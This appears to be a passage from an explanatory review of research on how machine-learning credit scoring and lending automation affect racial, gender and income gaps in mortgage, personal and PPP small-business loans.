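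These percentages are shares of the gain in accuracy for all borrowers combined, which can hide a large effect on a small group. In an early draft of the study, adding race to the nonlinear logit barely improved its accuracy, but raised the average predicted risk for Black borrowers from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent and lowered it for Asian borrowers from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent. Triangulation's small share of the gain in R-squared is therefore weak evidence that it hardly affected Black borrowers. The published abstract claims more than the table shows, because it attributes the changes in interest rates, and not just the gain in accuracy, primarily to flexibility.

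The same early estimates imply that withholding race from the model gives Black borrowers some protection, since including it would have raised their predicted risk. But a more flexible model weakens this protection by recovering part of the missing information. Flexibility can also raise the predicted risk of people with both a low income and a low credit score, even if race has no bearing on default, and withholding race does not prevent this.

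### Approvals and interest rates

Fuster and colleagues next estimated what lenders would do with the predictions. They assumed that at least two identical lenders compete for each borrower. Their break-even condition for the interest rate R is the earlier one with recovery after a default and the cost of funds added. For each dollar lent,

(1 − risk of default) × (1 + R) + risk of default × recovery = 1 + cost of funds

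The left side is what the lender expects to get back. After a default, the lender recovers 75 per cent of the home's value or the full amount owed, whichever is less, minus costs equal to 10 per cent of the loan. The cost of funds is the average mortgage rate in that quarter minus 0.3 percentage points. Because the models predict default only over three years, Fuster and colleagues scaled the predictions up to the life of the loan using a convention from the market for mortgage-backed securities.

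On a loan for 80 per cent of a home's value, the lender recovers about 84 cents per dollar after a default. If its funds cost 4 per cent, a borrower with a 2 per cent risk of default pays 4.41 per cent and one with a 4 per cent risk pays 4.84 per cent. On a loan for 95 per cent of the home's value, the lender recovers only 69 cents, and the two rates become 4.72 and 5.46 per cent. The same increase in predicted risk therefore raises the rate by 0.74 percentage points for a borrower with the smaller deposit, compared with 0.43 points for one with the larger deposit.

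Higher rates themselves raise the risk of default, so for some borrowers no rate breaks even, and the lender refuses them. The model therefore needs an estimate of the effect of rates on default, which the data can't supply directly. Lenders charge more to borrowers who already look risky, so those who pay high rates would default more often even if the rates had no effect. Fuster and colleagues limited the problem by using only fully documented loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought, where lenders had probably relied more on recorded facts than on personal impressions. The relationship between rates and default in their data was about 1.7 times as strong as the causal effect estimated in earlier research by Fuster and Willen, so they scaled it down.

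The table gives the results with the nonlinear logit and then with the forest. The spread is a borrower's interest rate minus the market average at the time, in percentage points.

| Group | Approved | Average spread | Standard deviation of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% → 93.3% | −0.108 → −0.123 | 0.274 → 0.322 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% → 91.1% | −0.083 → −0.090 | 0.296 → 0.356 |
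| Other | 88.9% → 89.5% | −0.083 → −0.088 | 0.296 → 0.360 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% → 86.4% | −0.031 → −0.008 | 0.333 → 0.414 |
| Black | 77.7% → 79.3% | 0.022 → 0.060 | 0.365 → 0.461 |

Approvals rose for every group, and most for Black borrowers. The gap in approvals between Black and White non-Hispanic borrowers narrowed from 12.6 to 11.8 points. This fits the earlier point about cutoffs, since the older model led lenders to refuse Black borrowers most often. Papers that cite the study as evidence that machine learning would approve fewer minority borrowers claim the opposite of what it found. In a later summary, Fuster and colleagues say that the new models would help disadvantaged groups get mortgages, but would lower rates for the groups that already had better ones.

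The average spread for Black borrowers rose by about 4 basis points (0.04 percentage points). On a $300,000 loan, that is about $120 more in the first year. White Hispanic borrowers' average spread rose by about 2 basis points, while the other groups' fell slightly. The gap between Black and White non-Hispanic borrowers grew from about 10 basis points to about 15.

The two averages cover different people, because the forest approves some borrowers whom the logit refuses, and vice versa. The $120 difference therefore doesn't mean that a typical Black borrower pays $120 more. The slides by Fuster and colleagues separate these cases, though they combine Black and Hispanic borrowers.

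| Average spread | Black and Hispanic borrowers | White and Asian borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both models | −0.04 → −0.03 | −0.10 → −0.12 |
| Approved only by the logit | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Approved only by the forest | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Among Black and Hispanic borrowers whom both models approve, the average spread rose by only about one basis point, so much of the increase in the overall average comes from newly approved borrowers, who pay one percentage point more than the market rate. They raise their group's average price, but they are better off if they want a loan on those terms. The borrowers who clearly lose are those whom only the logit approved, since they had a loan at 0.72 points above the market and now have none. Because total approvals rose, the net figure doesn't show these losses. Borrowers whose approval changed in either direction were probably only a few per cent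 of each group, because a larger number paying such high rates would have raised the overall averages more.

The spread of rates within groups changed much more than the averages did. The standard deviation rose 26 per cent for Black borrowers, from 0.365 to 0.461 percentage points, and 20 per cent for White non-Hispanic borrowers. Under the random forest, some Black borrowers would pay noticeably less and others more, and these changes mostly cancel in the average. Goldsmith-Pinkham singles out the effects within groups as particularly stark. An audit that compared only average prices by race would miss most of the redistribution.

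### How far the results carry over to real lending

The simulation includes only people who got a mortgage, so its approval rates are the share of these borrowers whom a break-even lender would accept. With the older model, the simulated lender turns away 22 per cent of Black borrowers to whom real lenders had lent. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than the levels. The data contain no repayment records for applicants whom lenders refused. Lending standards were strict in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, so lenders refused many applicants, probably including many of the people for whom a better model could make the most difference.

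The sample also excludes mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which are common among Black and Hispanic buyers with small down payments. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bore most of the default risk on the loans in the pricing exercise. A lender that sells its loans to them has less reason to set a separate rate for each small difference in predicted risk, since it mainly has to satisfy their rules and pay their fees. If those companies changed their models, the effects could be closer to the simulated ones.

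The simulation assumes perfect competition, which matters most for the borrowers who gain from the random forest. If lenders kept the savings as profit instead of passing them on, every group would pay higher prices on average than in the simulation.

Fuster and colleagues also hold the size of each loan and the deposit fixed. A borrower who is offered a higher rate might instead buy a cheaper home or wait and save, which would reduce some of the losses. The study also does not cover lenders that start to collect new kinds of data, such as records of rent payments or bank transactions, when they adopt machine learning. Both kinds of model used the same variables, so the results isolate the effect of the method and do not show what effect better information about each borrower would have.

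## Thin credit files: when the data say less about some borrowers

The mortgage comparison gave both kinds of model the same variables, but those variables can reveal much more about some borrowers than about others. US lenders rely heavily on credit files, which are records of people's past loans and payments compiled by companies called credit bureaus. Someone with two credit cards, a car loan and 15 years of payments has a detailed file, while someone who opened a first card last year has a *thin file*, with little evidence for a lender to use. Immigrants often start with no file, because US credit bureaus generally have no access to foreign records.

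A credit score is a number based on a person's credit file that ranks them by their risk of default. When the file contains little evidence, the score is *noisier*, meaning it is more often much too high or too low for the person's true risk.

### How noise hurts good borrowers

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 safe ones with a 4 per cent risk of default and 50 risky ones with a 16 per cent risk. The first group has full files, and the records correctly indicate whether an applicant is safe or risky for 90 per cent of its members. The second group has thin files, and the records are correct for only 60 per cent. The lender's model estimates each applicant's risk as the actual default rate of people with similar records.

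| | Full files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Safe applicants with good-looking records | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Risky applicants with good-looking records | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Predicted risk, good-looking record | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| Predicted risk, bad-looking record | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Safe applicants approved, cutoff of 8% | 45 | 0 |
| Safe applicants approved, cutoff of 12% | 45 | 50 |

Both predictions for thin files are close to the overall average of 10 per cent because the evidence is too weak to justify moving far from it. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 8 per cent, it approves 45 of the 50 safe applicants with full files and none of those with thin files, even though the model is calibrated for both groups. A more flexible model could not help, since 8.8 per cent is the correct default rate for people with those records.

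With a cutoff of 12 per cent, the lender approves everyone with a thin file, including all 50 risky applicants. Noise therefore hurts safe borrowers when the cutoff is stricter than their group's average risk, and helps risky borrowers when the cutoff is looser.

### Measuring the noise

In *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson measured how noisy credit scores are for different groups of US mortgage applicants. They linked anonymised credit files for 50 million people, from the credit bureau TransUnion, to property records and marketing data. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score.

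Credit files don't record whether a lender turned someone down. Blattner and Nelson counted a mortgage lender's enquiry as an application and treated the application as rejected if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. This is an approximation, since it treats people who changed their minds as rejected too.

It was harder to find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which Fuster and colleagues could not tell from their data. Because more than 90 per cent of the rejected applicants had some other loan or credit card, Blattner and Nelson counted applicants as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years.

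They checked this substitute measure on approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they could also see. Their figures imply that 42 per cent of those who fell this far behind on another debt also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with about 4 per cent of the rest. But the measure missed about two thirds of those who fell behind on their mortgages, so it is a useful guide to mortgage default but cannot replace data on mortgage payments.

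The AUC, which measures how well the score ranks people by risk, was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The gap by income was larger, with 0.787 for the lowest-income quarter of applicants and 0.868 for the others.

The size of the racial gap is less certain than its existence. Blattner and Nelson inferred race from names and addresses, and pooled all minorities into one group. When they used borrowers' self-reported race, the gap shrank from 0.058 to 0.025. But that check covered only approved applicants, among whom gaps tend to be smaller anyway.

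### The model or the records?

One possible cause is that the scoring model does not fit minority borrowers. US law bars lenders from using race, so a model could miss patterns that apply only to a minority, as one did for the city students in Morgenstern and Roth's admissions example. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, with up to 219 variables from the credit file. They then trained a separate model for each group and tried giving the groups equal weight in a shared model.

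| Model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
| XGBoost | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, equal weights | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Moving from logistic regression to XGBoost raised the AUC by 0.054 for minority applicants and 0.052 for non-minority applicants, so the gap between the two groups hardly narrowed. XGBoost ranked minority applicants slightly more accurately than VantageScore ranked non-minority applicants.

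Using a separate model for each group made almost no difference. The models relied on similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that a shared model would not miss patterns specific to one group. Withholding race therefore explains little of the gap in accuracy.

The contents of the files explain much more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score also worked less well for people with a serious past default, which minority applicants were also about twice as likely to have. Blattner said in Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) that a single default several years ago "may not tell much about the future."

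Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine types, based on how thick the file was, whether it included a mortgage and whether it showed past defaults. Minority applicants more often had the types that are hard to score, and this accounted for 46 per cent of the racial gap in AUC. For the income gap, the share was 53 per cent.

The rest of the gap was between people with the same type of file, mostly those who had never defaulted. For thin files with no past default, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority ones. For thin files with a serious default, the figures were 0.688 and 0.665. A minority borrower's first default seems especially hard to predict.

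Adding records of payday loans, which the main credit bureaus often lack, did not narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson offer only suggestive evidence that less stable incomes make some defaults inherently harder to predict. If they are right, adding more data to thin files would solve only part of the problem.

### What equal precision would change

To estimate what the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender that has two pieces of evidence about each applicant, the credit score and everything else it knows. Each equals the applicant's true risk plus random noise. The lender combines them with the average risk of the applicant's group:

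estimated risk = weighted average of (credit score, other evidence, group average)

The weight on the score depends on its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The weight on the group average depends on how much true risk varies within the group. The noisier the score, the less weight the lender gives it and the closer the estimate stays to the group average, as with the thin files in the example.

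They could not observe the amount of noise directly, so they inferred it partly from borrowers whom lenders only just approved. If lenders had no useful information, these marginal borrowers would default as often as the average borrower. The two default rates differ more when lenders have better information.

Marginal borrowers are hard to identify in ordinary records. But the Community Reinvestment Act requires US regulators to examine periodically whether banks lend enough in low-income areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and later has three extra defaults, its marginal borrowers default at a rate of 30 per cent. The estimated default rate was 6.9 per cent for marginal minority borrowers, compared with an average of 5.5 per cent for minority borrowers, and 6.3 per cent for marginal non-minority borrowers, compared with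 an average of 4.2 per cent for non-minority borrowers.

Blattner and Nelson combined these rates with data on scores, approvals and defaults. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores. They then simulated a market in which both groups' scores were equally precise but everyone's true risk stayed the same.

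The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4 to 45.4 per cent, while the rate for others stayed at 54.5 per cent, so the gap fell by almost half, from 17.1 to 9.1 points. Lenders also refused fewer minority applicants who were safe enough to approve and approved fewer who were too risky. For both mistakes, the gap between the groups shrank by about half or more.

Equal precision would raise the approval rate for low-income applicants only from 35.7 to 36.5 per cent, leaving a gap of 17 points, although the paper's abstract says it would halve disparities for "disadvantaged groups". Their scores were only about 1.2 times as noisy as those of other applicants, and more precise scores also help lenders to spot risky applicants. The estimates for this group are also less reliable, because the examinations had a less certain effect on lending to them.

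Even for minority applicants, a reduction of half is probably optimistic. The simulation makes the scores equally precise without specifying how, but if some of the noise comes from unpredictable incomes, no change to the records could achieve that. The simulated lender also knows each group's average risk and adjusts for it, which real lenders may not do by race.

### Better models and new data

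Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more hopeful about better models. In *Credit Scores*, they compared a widely used credit score with a machine learning model of default. Their model was more accurate than the score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and these borrowers moved up in the ranking. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's results, in which XGBoost also helped minority applicants. A better model can make fuller use of a poor record while a gap remains, because other people's records are still more informative.

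*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern when it compared neighbourhoods, using credit files from 2000 to 2021. It defined lower-income areas as those with a median income below 80 per cent of that of the surrounding metropolitan area. XGBoost predicted default better than logistic regression in both kinds of area, but both methods predicted it less well in the lower-income ones.

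They then simulated a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The lender used XGBoost and applied the same cutoff to everyone, set to maximize profit. Among people who would repay, it approved 91 per cent of those living outside lower-income areas but only 85 per cent of those living in them. A lower cutoff for lower-income areas could close this gap, though it is unclear whether US law would allow one.

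With the lower cutoff, the share of residents of lower-income areas who would get a loan and then default rose from 2.3 to 4.1 per cent, although many more residents gained a loan they could repay. Closing the gap reduced the simulated lender's profit by about 0.6 per cent, but XGBoost with separate cutoffs was still more profitable than logistic regression with a single cutoff. A lender could therefore use part of the profit from a better model to make up for the weaker evidence about some applicants.

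Another approach is to collect better evidence. Bank accounts show income, spending and savings, even for people who have never borrowed. Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested the value of this *cash-flow data* in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They combined bank account data with credit files for people who had opened credit accounts in 2018 and 2019 to predict who would default within a year. The approval rates below are for a cautious lender that accepts only applicants with a predicted default risk of 3 per cent or less.

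| Method and data | AUC | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit files | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, credit files and bank accounts | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| XGBoost, credit files | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| XGBoost, credit files and bank accounts | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Machine learning raised the AUC about six times as much as the new data did. It also improved accuracy for every racial, income and credit-history group that Zhao and Cochran examined. Approvals rose most consistently for people with recent serious payment problems. For low- and moderate-income people, the clearest change was that the lender approved fewer who went on to default. This spares them a debt they could not repay, but some of them also lose access to credit.

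The effect on approvals also depended on the lender's cutoff, as the theory predicts. Machine learning raised approvals less, or reduced them, at lenders that accept riskier borrowers.

These results are weak evidence about thin files because the study included few of them. About 2,000 people had no conventional credit score, and about 3,000 more had a score but at most two accounts. Zhao and Cochran considered these groups too small for reliable results. They expect bank data would have helped more if the sample had included more such people, but they could not test this.

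Bank data alone gave an AUC of 0.799, well below that of the credit files, but a prediction of that quality could still be valuable for someone who has no credit file. There is some support for this from small businesses. FinRegLab (2025) reported that, in a study of more than 38,000 loans from two online lenders, cash-flow data were particularly helpful for assessing young firms and owners short of money.

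### Do equal scores mean equal repayment?

The best current figures on racial gaps in credit scores come from *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025), which linked credit files for more than 25 million people to census and tax records instead of guessing race from names and addresses. In 2020, the average VantageScore 4.0 was 746 for Asian people, 719 for White people, 670 for Hispanic people, 641 for American Indian and Alaska Native people, and 621 for Black people. The gap between White and Black people was 97 points at age 30 and still 92 at age 60.

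Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47 per cent of White people and 39 per cent of Asian people. The score therefore understated the average risk of Black people relative to White people with the same score.

But among people who repaid, meaning they had no serious late payment in the next four years, Black people's scores averaged 71 points lower than White people's. Bakker and colleagues note that if groups repay at different rates, only a score that predicted repayment perfectly could remove both discrepancies.

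Noise can produce the first discrepancy, in which equal scores correspond to different default rates, when the groups' true risks differ. Suppose it randomly adds or subtracts 50 points. Someone who scores 650 then usually deserves 600 if most people in their group do, or 700 if most people in their group deserve that. The person who deserves 700 is the safer borrower, though their scores are equal. Simulations by Blattner and Nelson confirm that noise can have this effect without any systematic bias in the score. The second discrepancy, in which one group's repayers have lower scores on average, would arise even without noise. Many people who deserve a score of only 600 still repay, and the first group has more of them.

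More accurate scores could therefore affect Black borrowers in opposite ways. Bakker and colleagues point out that a score that captured the difference in average repayment would widen the racial gap. But better evidence about individuals would help the Black borrowers who will repay and now look riskier than they are. Which effect is larger for a particular lender depends on what the new model or data add.

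Much of the difference in repayment appears early in adult life. According to the current abstract by Bakker and colleagues, 73 per cent of Black people and 36 per cent of White people have a payment at least 90 days late on their credit file by age 30. Differences in income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35 per cent of such gaps.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that thin files may themselves result from early missed payments, which make it harder to borrow again. Blattner and Nelson stress that being refused credit also gives people fewer chances to build a record, so lenders remain uncertain about them. Both could be true of the same person. In the Stanford HAI article, Blattner proposes that lenders make some loans to people with relatively low scores and see who repays. Lenders would lose money at first, but they would gain information that no model could extract from the existing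 files.

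## What lenders' own algorithms did to racial and gender gaps

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated lenders, which approve and price loans exactly as their models recommend. Real lenders have other data and other aims, and studies of their algorithms differ on which groups do better or worse, partly because the studies used different benchmarks, such as accurate prices or human loan officers.

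Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, audited a large US fintech platform, an online business whose software approves and prices every loan without human involvement. Their main data cover 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including each month's repayments. They also had every variable the platform's model used to predict default, which outside researchers rarely get, but the platform withheld the model's risk score.

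US lenders may not ask applicants for personal loans about their race or sex, so the platform estimated both. It estimated race by combining a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood, a method regulators also use, and gender from first names. Coots and colleagues used the resulting probabilities as weights, so a borrower with a 70 per cent chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black borrower in the group's total.

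### Why the audit compared profits

Auditors often start by comparing groups' approval rates or interest rates, but a gap in either may simply reflect a difference in risk. If they adjust for risk by controlling for every variable in a model that doesn't use race, no racial gap can remain in its decisions, even if the model badly misjudges one group.

A higher default rate in one group doesn't necessarily mean the lender held that group to a looser standard. Suppose a lender knows everyone's true risk of default and approves anyone, in either group, whose risk is below 10 per cent. Half the approved borrowers in group A have a 2 per cent risk and half have 4 per cent, while in group B half have 6 per cent and half have 8. Group A will default at a rate of 3 per cent and group B at 7 per cent.

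A lender can also hold two groups to different standards even when their approved borrowers default at the same rate. Suppose half the applicants in group C have a 2 per cent risk of default and half have an 8 per cent risk, and the lender approves them all. In group D, half have a 5 per cent risk and half have an 8 per cent risk, but the lender refuses anyone above 6 per cent. Approved borrowers in both groups default at a rate of 5 per cent, but the lender refused people in D who were no riskier than some it approved in C.

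Economists call this the problem of *inframarginality*. A cutoff determines the outcome for people close to it, at the margin, but a group's default rate is an average that also includes everyone safely below it.

The profit test avoids much of this problem when a lender sets a separate price for each borrower. A lender that estimates risk correctly charges riskier borrowers just enough extra to cover their extra defaults, so it should earn about the same on loans to every group. Suppose it wants to earn 8 per cent on one-year loans and recovers nothing after a default. It sets the interest rate R so that

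(1 − estimated risk) × (1 + R) = 1.08

| Estimated risk | Actual risk | Interest rate | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| 8% | 8% | 17.4% | 8.0% |
| 8% | 9% | 17.4% | 6.8% |
| 4% | 3% | 12.5% | 9.1% |

In the first two rows, one group defaults twice as often as the other, but the lender earns the same return on both. In the third, the lender underestimates the risk by one point and earns too little. In the last, it overestimates the risk and earns too much, at the borrowers' expense.

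Real borrowers repay monthly, and some repay early or stop partway. Coots and colleagues therefore used the internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the repayments, discounted for when they arrive, equal the amount lent. They pooled each group's payments by month and calculated one rate per group.

### Who paid too little and who paid too much

The lender earned 7.7 per cent a year on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3 to 8.8 per cent on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1 per cent on loans to women and 8.3 per cent on loans to men.

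| Group | Average interest rate, including fees | Default rate | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

An audit of average interest rates would have been misleading because it would not have accounted for differences in default rates. Black borrowers paid more than White borrowers, but the difference was too small to cover their higher rate of default. Women and men paid almost the same, which would have looked fair even though women defaulted less.

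Unequal returns do not always mean that a lender has misjudged risk. Like many lenders, this platform wanted a higher return on riskier loans, so it might have accepted a lower return from a group it considered especially safe. But its profit targets were among the highest for Black borrowers and for men. If it had judged risk correctly, loans to these groups should have been slightly more profitable than loans to others.

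Another possibility is that some groups shop around more and accept only offers that are cheap for their risk. Coots and colleagues checked this with a second dataset of about 125,000 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. Loans to Black borrowers and to men would still have been less profitable, so differences in shopping probably do not explain the gaps.

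The most likely cause is miscalibration. Coots and colleagues did not have the platform's risk score, so they trained their own group-blind XGBoost model on the same variables. Its predictions were accurate on average for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

This is good evidence about what the permitted variables can predict, but weaker evidence about the platform's model, which may have used those variables differently. Coots and colleagues therefore also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, whom the platform presumably considered about equally risky. Among them, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. So the platform's score seems to have had the same flaw as the reconstruction.

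Even a well-built group-blind model can have this flaw, because group membership may help predict default in ways the permitted variables don't capture. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers in some groups may be more likely to have relatives and friends who can help in a crisis, though they could not test this.

### Adding race and gender

Coots and colleagues then trained a second model that also used the estimated probabilities of race and gender. This model was calibrated for every group they examined. US law forbids lenders from using such a model, so the exercise only illustrates what would happen if they did.

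The new information hardly improved the ranking of borrowers, raising the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error. It had a much larger effect on decisions. Approval rates fell by about 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.5 points for men, and rose by about 1 point for the other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates rose by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and hardly changed for anyone else. The average loan to a Black borrower was about $8,700, on which an extra 0.8 points would cost roughly $3.50 a month.

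More accurate predictions would therefore leave Black borrowers as a group worse off. Women would be better off, because the blind model's error had put them at a disadvantage. Leaving out race and gender protected Black borrowers but overcharged women, so it is hard to defend or condemn the practice as a whole by its effects.

The blind model's error may also help some Black borrowers and hurt others. Those who repay have had a loan at a good price, but those who got the loan only because the model underestimated their risk, and then defaulted, may have been better off without it.

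The size of these gaps is uncertain. Guessing race from names and neighbourhoods puts some people in the wrong group, which tends to shrink the measured differences between groups, so the true gaps may be larger. The loans also ran through the pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen in 2019. If it affected some groups' ability to repay more than others', the gaps could be different in ordinary years.

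The audit covers one lender, but its findings are consistent with other research. Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores understate the average risk of Black people relative to White people with the same score. Coots and colleagues cite a study of high-risk borrowers in which credit scores overstated women's risk.

The profit test is also limited to loans that the lender made, so the audit is evidence about the platform's prices but not about its refusals. A lender could refuse half of all qualified minority applicants at random, price loans to the other half correctly and still pass the test.

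### Algorithms and loan officers

An algorithm that misjudges some groups may still be fairer than the people it replaced. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2018) applied a profit test to human examiners at a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom. Because the lender assigned applications to examiners almost at random, the study could identify marginal applicants, whom a stricter examiner would have refused and a more lenient one approved. It found significant bias against immigrants and older people when it measured long-run profit, but none when it used the short-run measure by which the lender judged its examiners. The examiners may simply have pursued the target they were given, so a model trained to meet the same target could repeat the bias without any prejudice.

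US mortgages allow a more direct comparison. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed equivalent risks. It covered loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac package for investors and loans that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures. For both kinds, someone other than the lender bears most of the loss if the borrower defaults.

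Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimate that this cost them more than $450 million a year in total. The gaps were about as large at fintech lenders as at other lenders for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. For FHA loans, fintech lenders had smaller gaps, both on mortgages issued between 2009 and 2015 and on refinancing loans issued in 2018 and 2019.

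Software can overcharge a group even when no loan officer is prejudiced. Coots and colleagues describe how a lender that wants the highest profit might charge more to borrowers who seem willing to pay more. If that willingness differs between groups, prices will too, even when the groups are equally risky. A more capable pricing model could be better at finding such borrowers, which would benefit only the lender, whereas a better model for predicting default can also help safe borrowers.

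In the mortgage study, minority borrowers paid too much for their risk, while in the fintech audit, Black borrowers paid too little for theirs on the platform's personal loans. Both findings can be true because the studies cover different products, lenders and years. One plausible reason for the difference is that errors in predicting default affect prices most when the lender bases them on its own predictions, as the platform did. When another institution bears most of the risk, those errors affect the price less, and other reasons for charging more account for more of it.

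Even a perfectly consistent algorithm can leave large gaps in approvals. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) examined applications that had also gone through the government's race-blind automated underwriting systems. These systems were less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home. Risk factors in the data explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points, at least some of which came from risk factors missing from the data. Taking the final decisions away from human staff would probably do little to narrow the gap in this market, because most of it comes from information that the software also uses.

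### Automation without risk prediction

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which Congress created in March 2020 to support small businesses through the pandemic, let researchers study automation separately from the prediction of default. Private lenders lent about $800 billion. The government set each loan at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll, fixed the interest rate at 1 per cent, and guaranteed the loan in full, so lenders did not need to predict whether a firm would repay. They did have to choose whom to serve first, because some received 100 or even 1,000 times their usual number of applications.

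Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, inferred the race of the owners behind 4.18 million of these loans, mainly from names and locations. Black-owned firms received 3.3 per cent of the loans from small banks, 6.2 per cent from the four largest banks, and 26.5 per cent from fintech lenders, which had the most automated systems. Fintech lenders made 17.4 per cent of all the loans but 53.6 per cent of those to Black-owned firms.

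Different lenders attract different customers, so these figures alone do not establish that automation was the cause. Howell and colleagues therefore followed 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated during the programme by outsourcing their processing to software firms. At the banks that used the fintech firm Biz2Credit, applicants saw the same website as before, but software now checked their documents and made the decision.

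At the average bank that automated, the share of loans that went to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4 per cent to 12 per cent. Some of this increase might have happened anyway. The share rose 6 percentage points more than at similar banks that did not automate, or 4.3 points more after Howell and colleagues accounted for loan size and the firm's location, industry and type.

The drop from 6 points to 4.3 reflects one benefit of automation, which is that it makes small loans worthwhile for lenders. Lenders earned a fee of 5 per cent on loans of up to $350,000. A loan of $24,000, about the average for a Black-owned firm, brought in about $1,200, while one of $110,000, about the average for a White-owned firm, brought in $5,500. A bank that processes applications by hand has a reason to handle the larger one first, whoever owns the firm. Automated lenders could also serve areas with few bank branches,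 where more of the firms were Black-owned.

Prejudice appears to explain part of what remains. Howell and colleagues found that automation raised lending to Black-owned firms more in places with greater hostility towards Black people, according to six measures that included racist internet searches and tests of implicit bias. Further evidence comes from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintech lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get the loan at conventional lenders, but there was no gap at fintech lenders.

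Chernenko, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Applications or Approvals*, reached a different conclusion about fintech approvals. They used a Federal Reserve survey that asked more than 15,000 small businesses whether and where they had applied for a PPP loan, and whether they had received one. Applications from Black-owned firms were 7.4 percentage points less likely to succeed at banks than those from similar white-owned firms, and 8.4 points less likely at fintech lenders. According to this survey, fintech lenders reached more Black-owned firms because more of them applied there, not because the lenders treated applications more equally.

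Chernenko and colleagues think the two results differ because of paperwork. Lendio checked that applications were complete before passing them on, so its data, unlike the survey's, leave out firms that could not assemble the documents. Firms had to prove they existed before the pandemic and work out how much they could borrow under rules that kept changing, and Black-owned firms were less likely to have an accountant or lawyer to ask. Among firms that did not apply, Black owners were also more likely to say the process was too confusing or that they had missed the deadline. Software doesn't treat applicants differently because of their names, but most fintech lenders had no staff to phone an owner who had uploaded the wrong tax form.

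This explanation would reconcile the two approval results, since automation could remove prejudice from decisions on complete applications and still disadvantage firms that needed help to complete one. It doesn't undermine the study of the 20 banks, which compared each bank with itself over time. However, that study used only approved loans, so its results could reflect changes in approvals, in who applied, or both.

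### What the algorithm replaced

Whether an algorithm leaves someone worse off depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a lender using a new model offers a woman a loan at 20 per cent. She gains if a prejudiced loan officer would otherwise have refused her, but she loses if the lender would have charged her 17 per cent under its previous model. If no lender served her before, the offer helps her unless she takes the loan and cannot repay.

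When software replaces a loan officer, people whom the officer favoured and people who relied on the officer's help may be worse off. At the banks that automated during the pandemic, the average share of loans that went to White-owned firms fell from 85.0 to 74.4 per cent. The number of loans to these firms may not have fallen, because automation also lets a bank process more applications. But the loan programme's first $349 billion ran out in less than two weeks, and when money is short, a loan to one firm leaves less for others.

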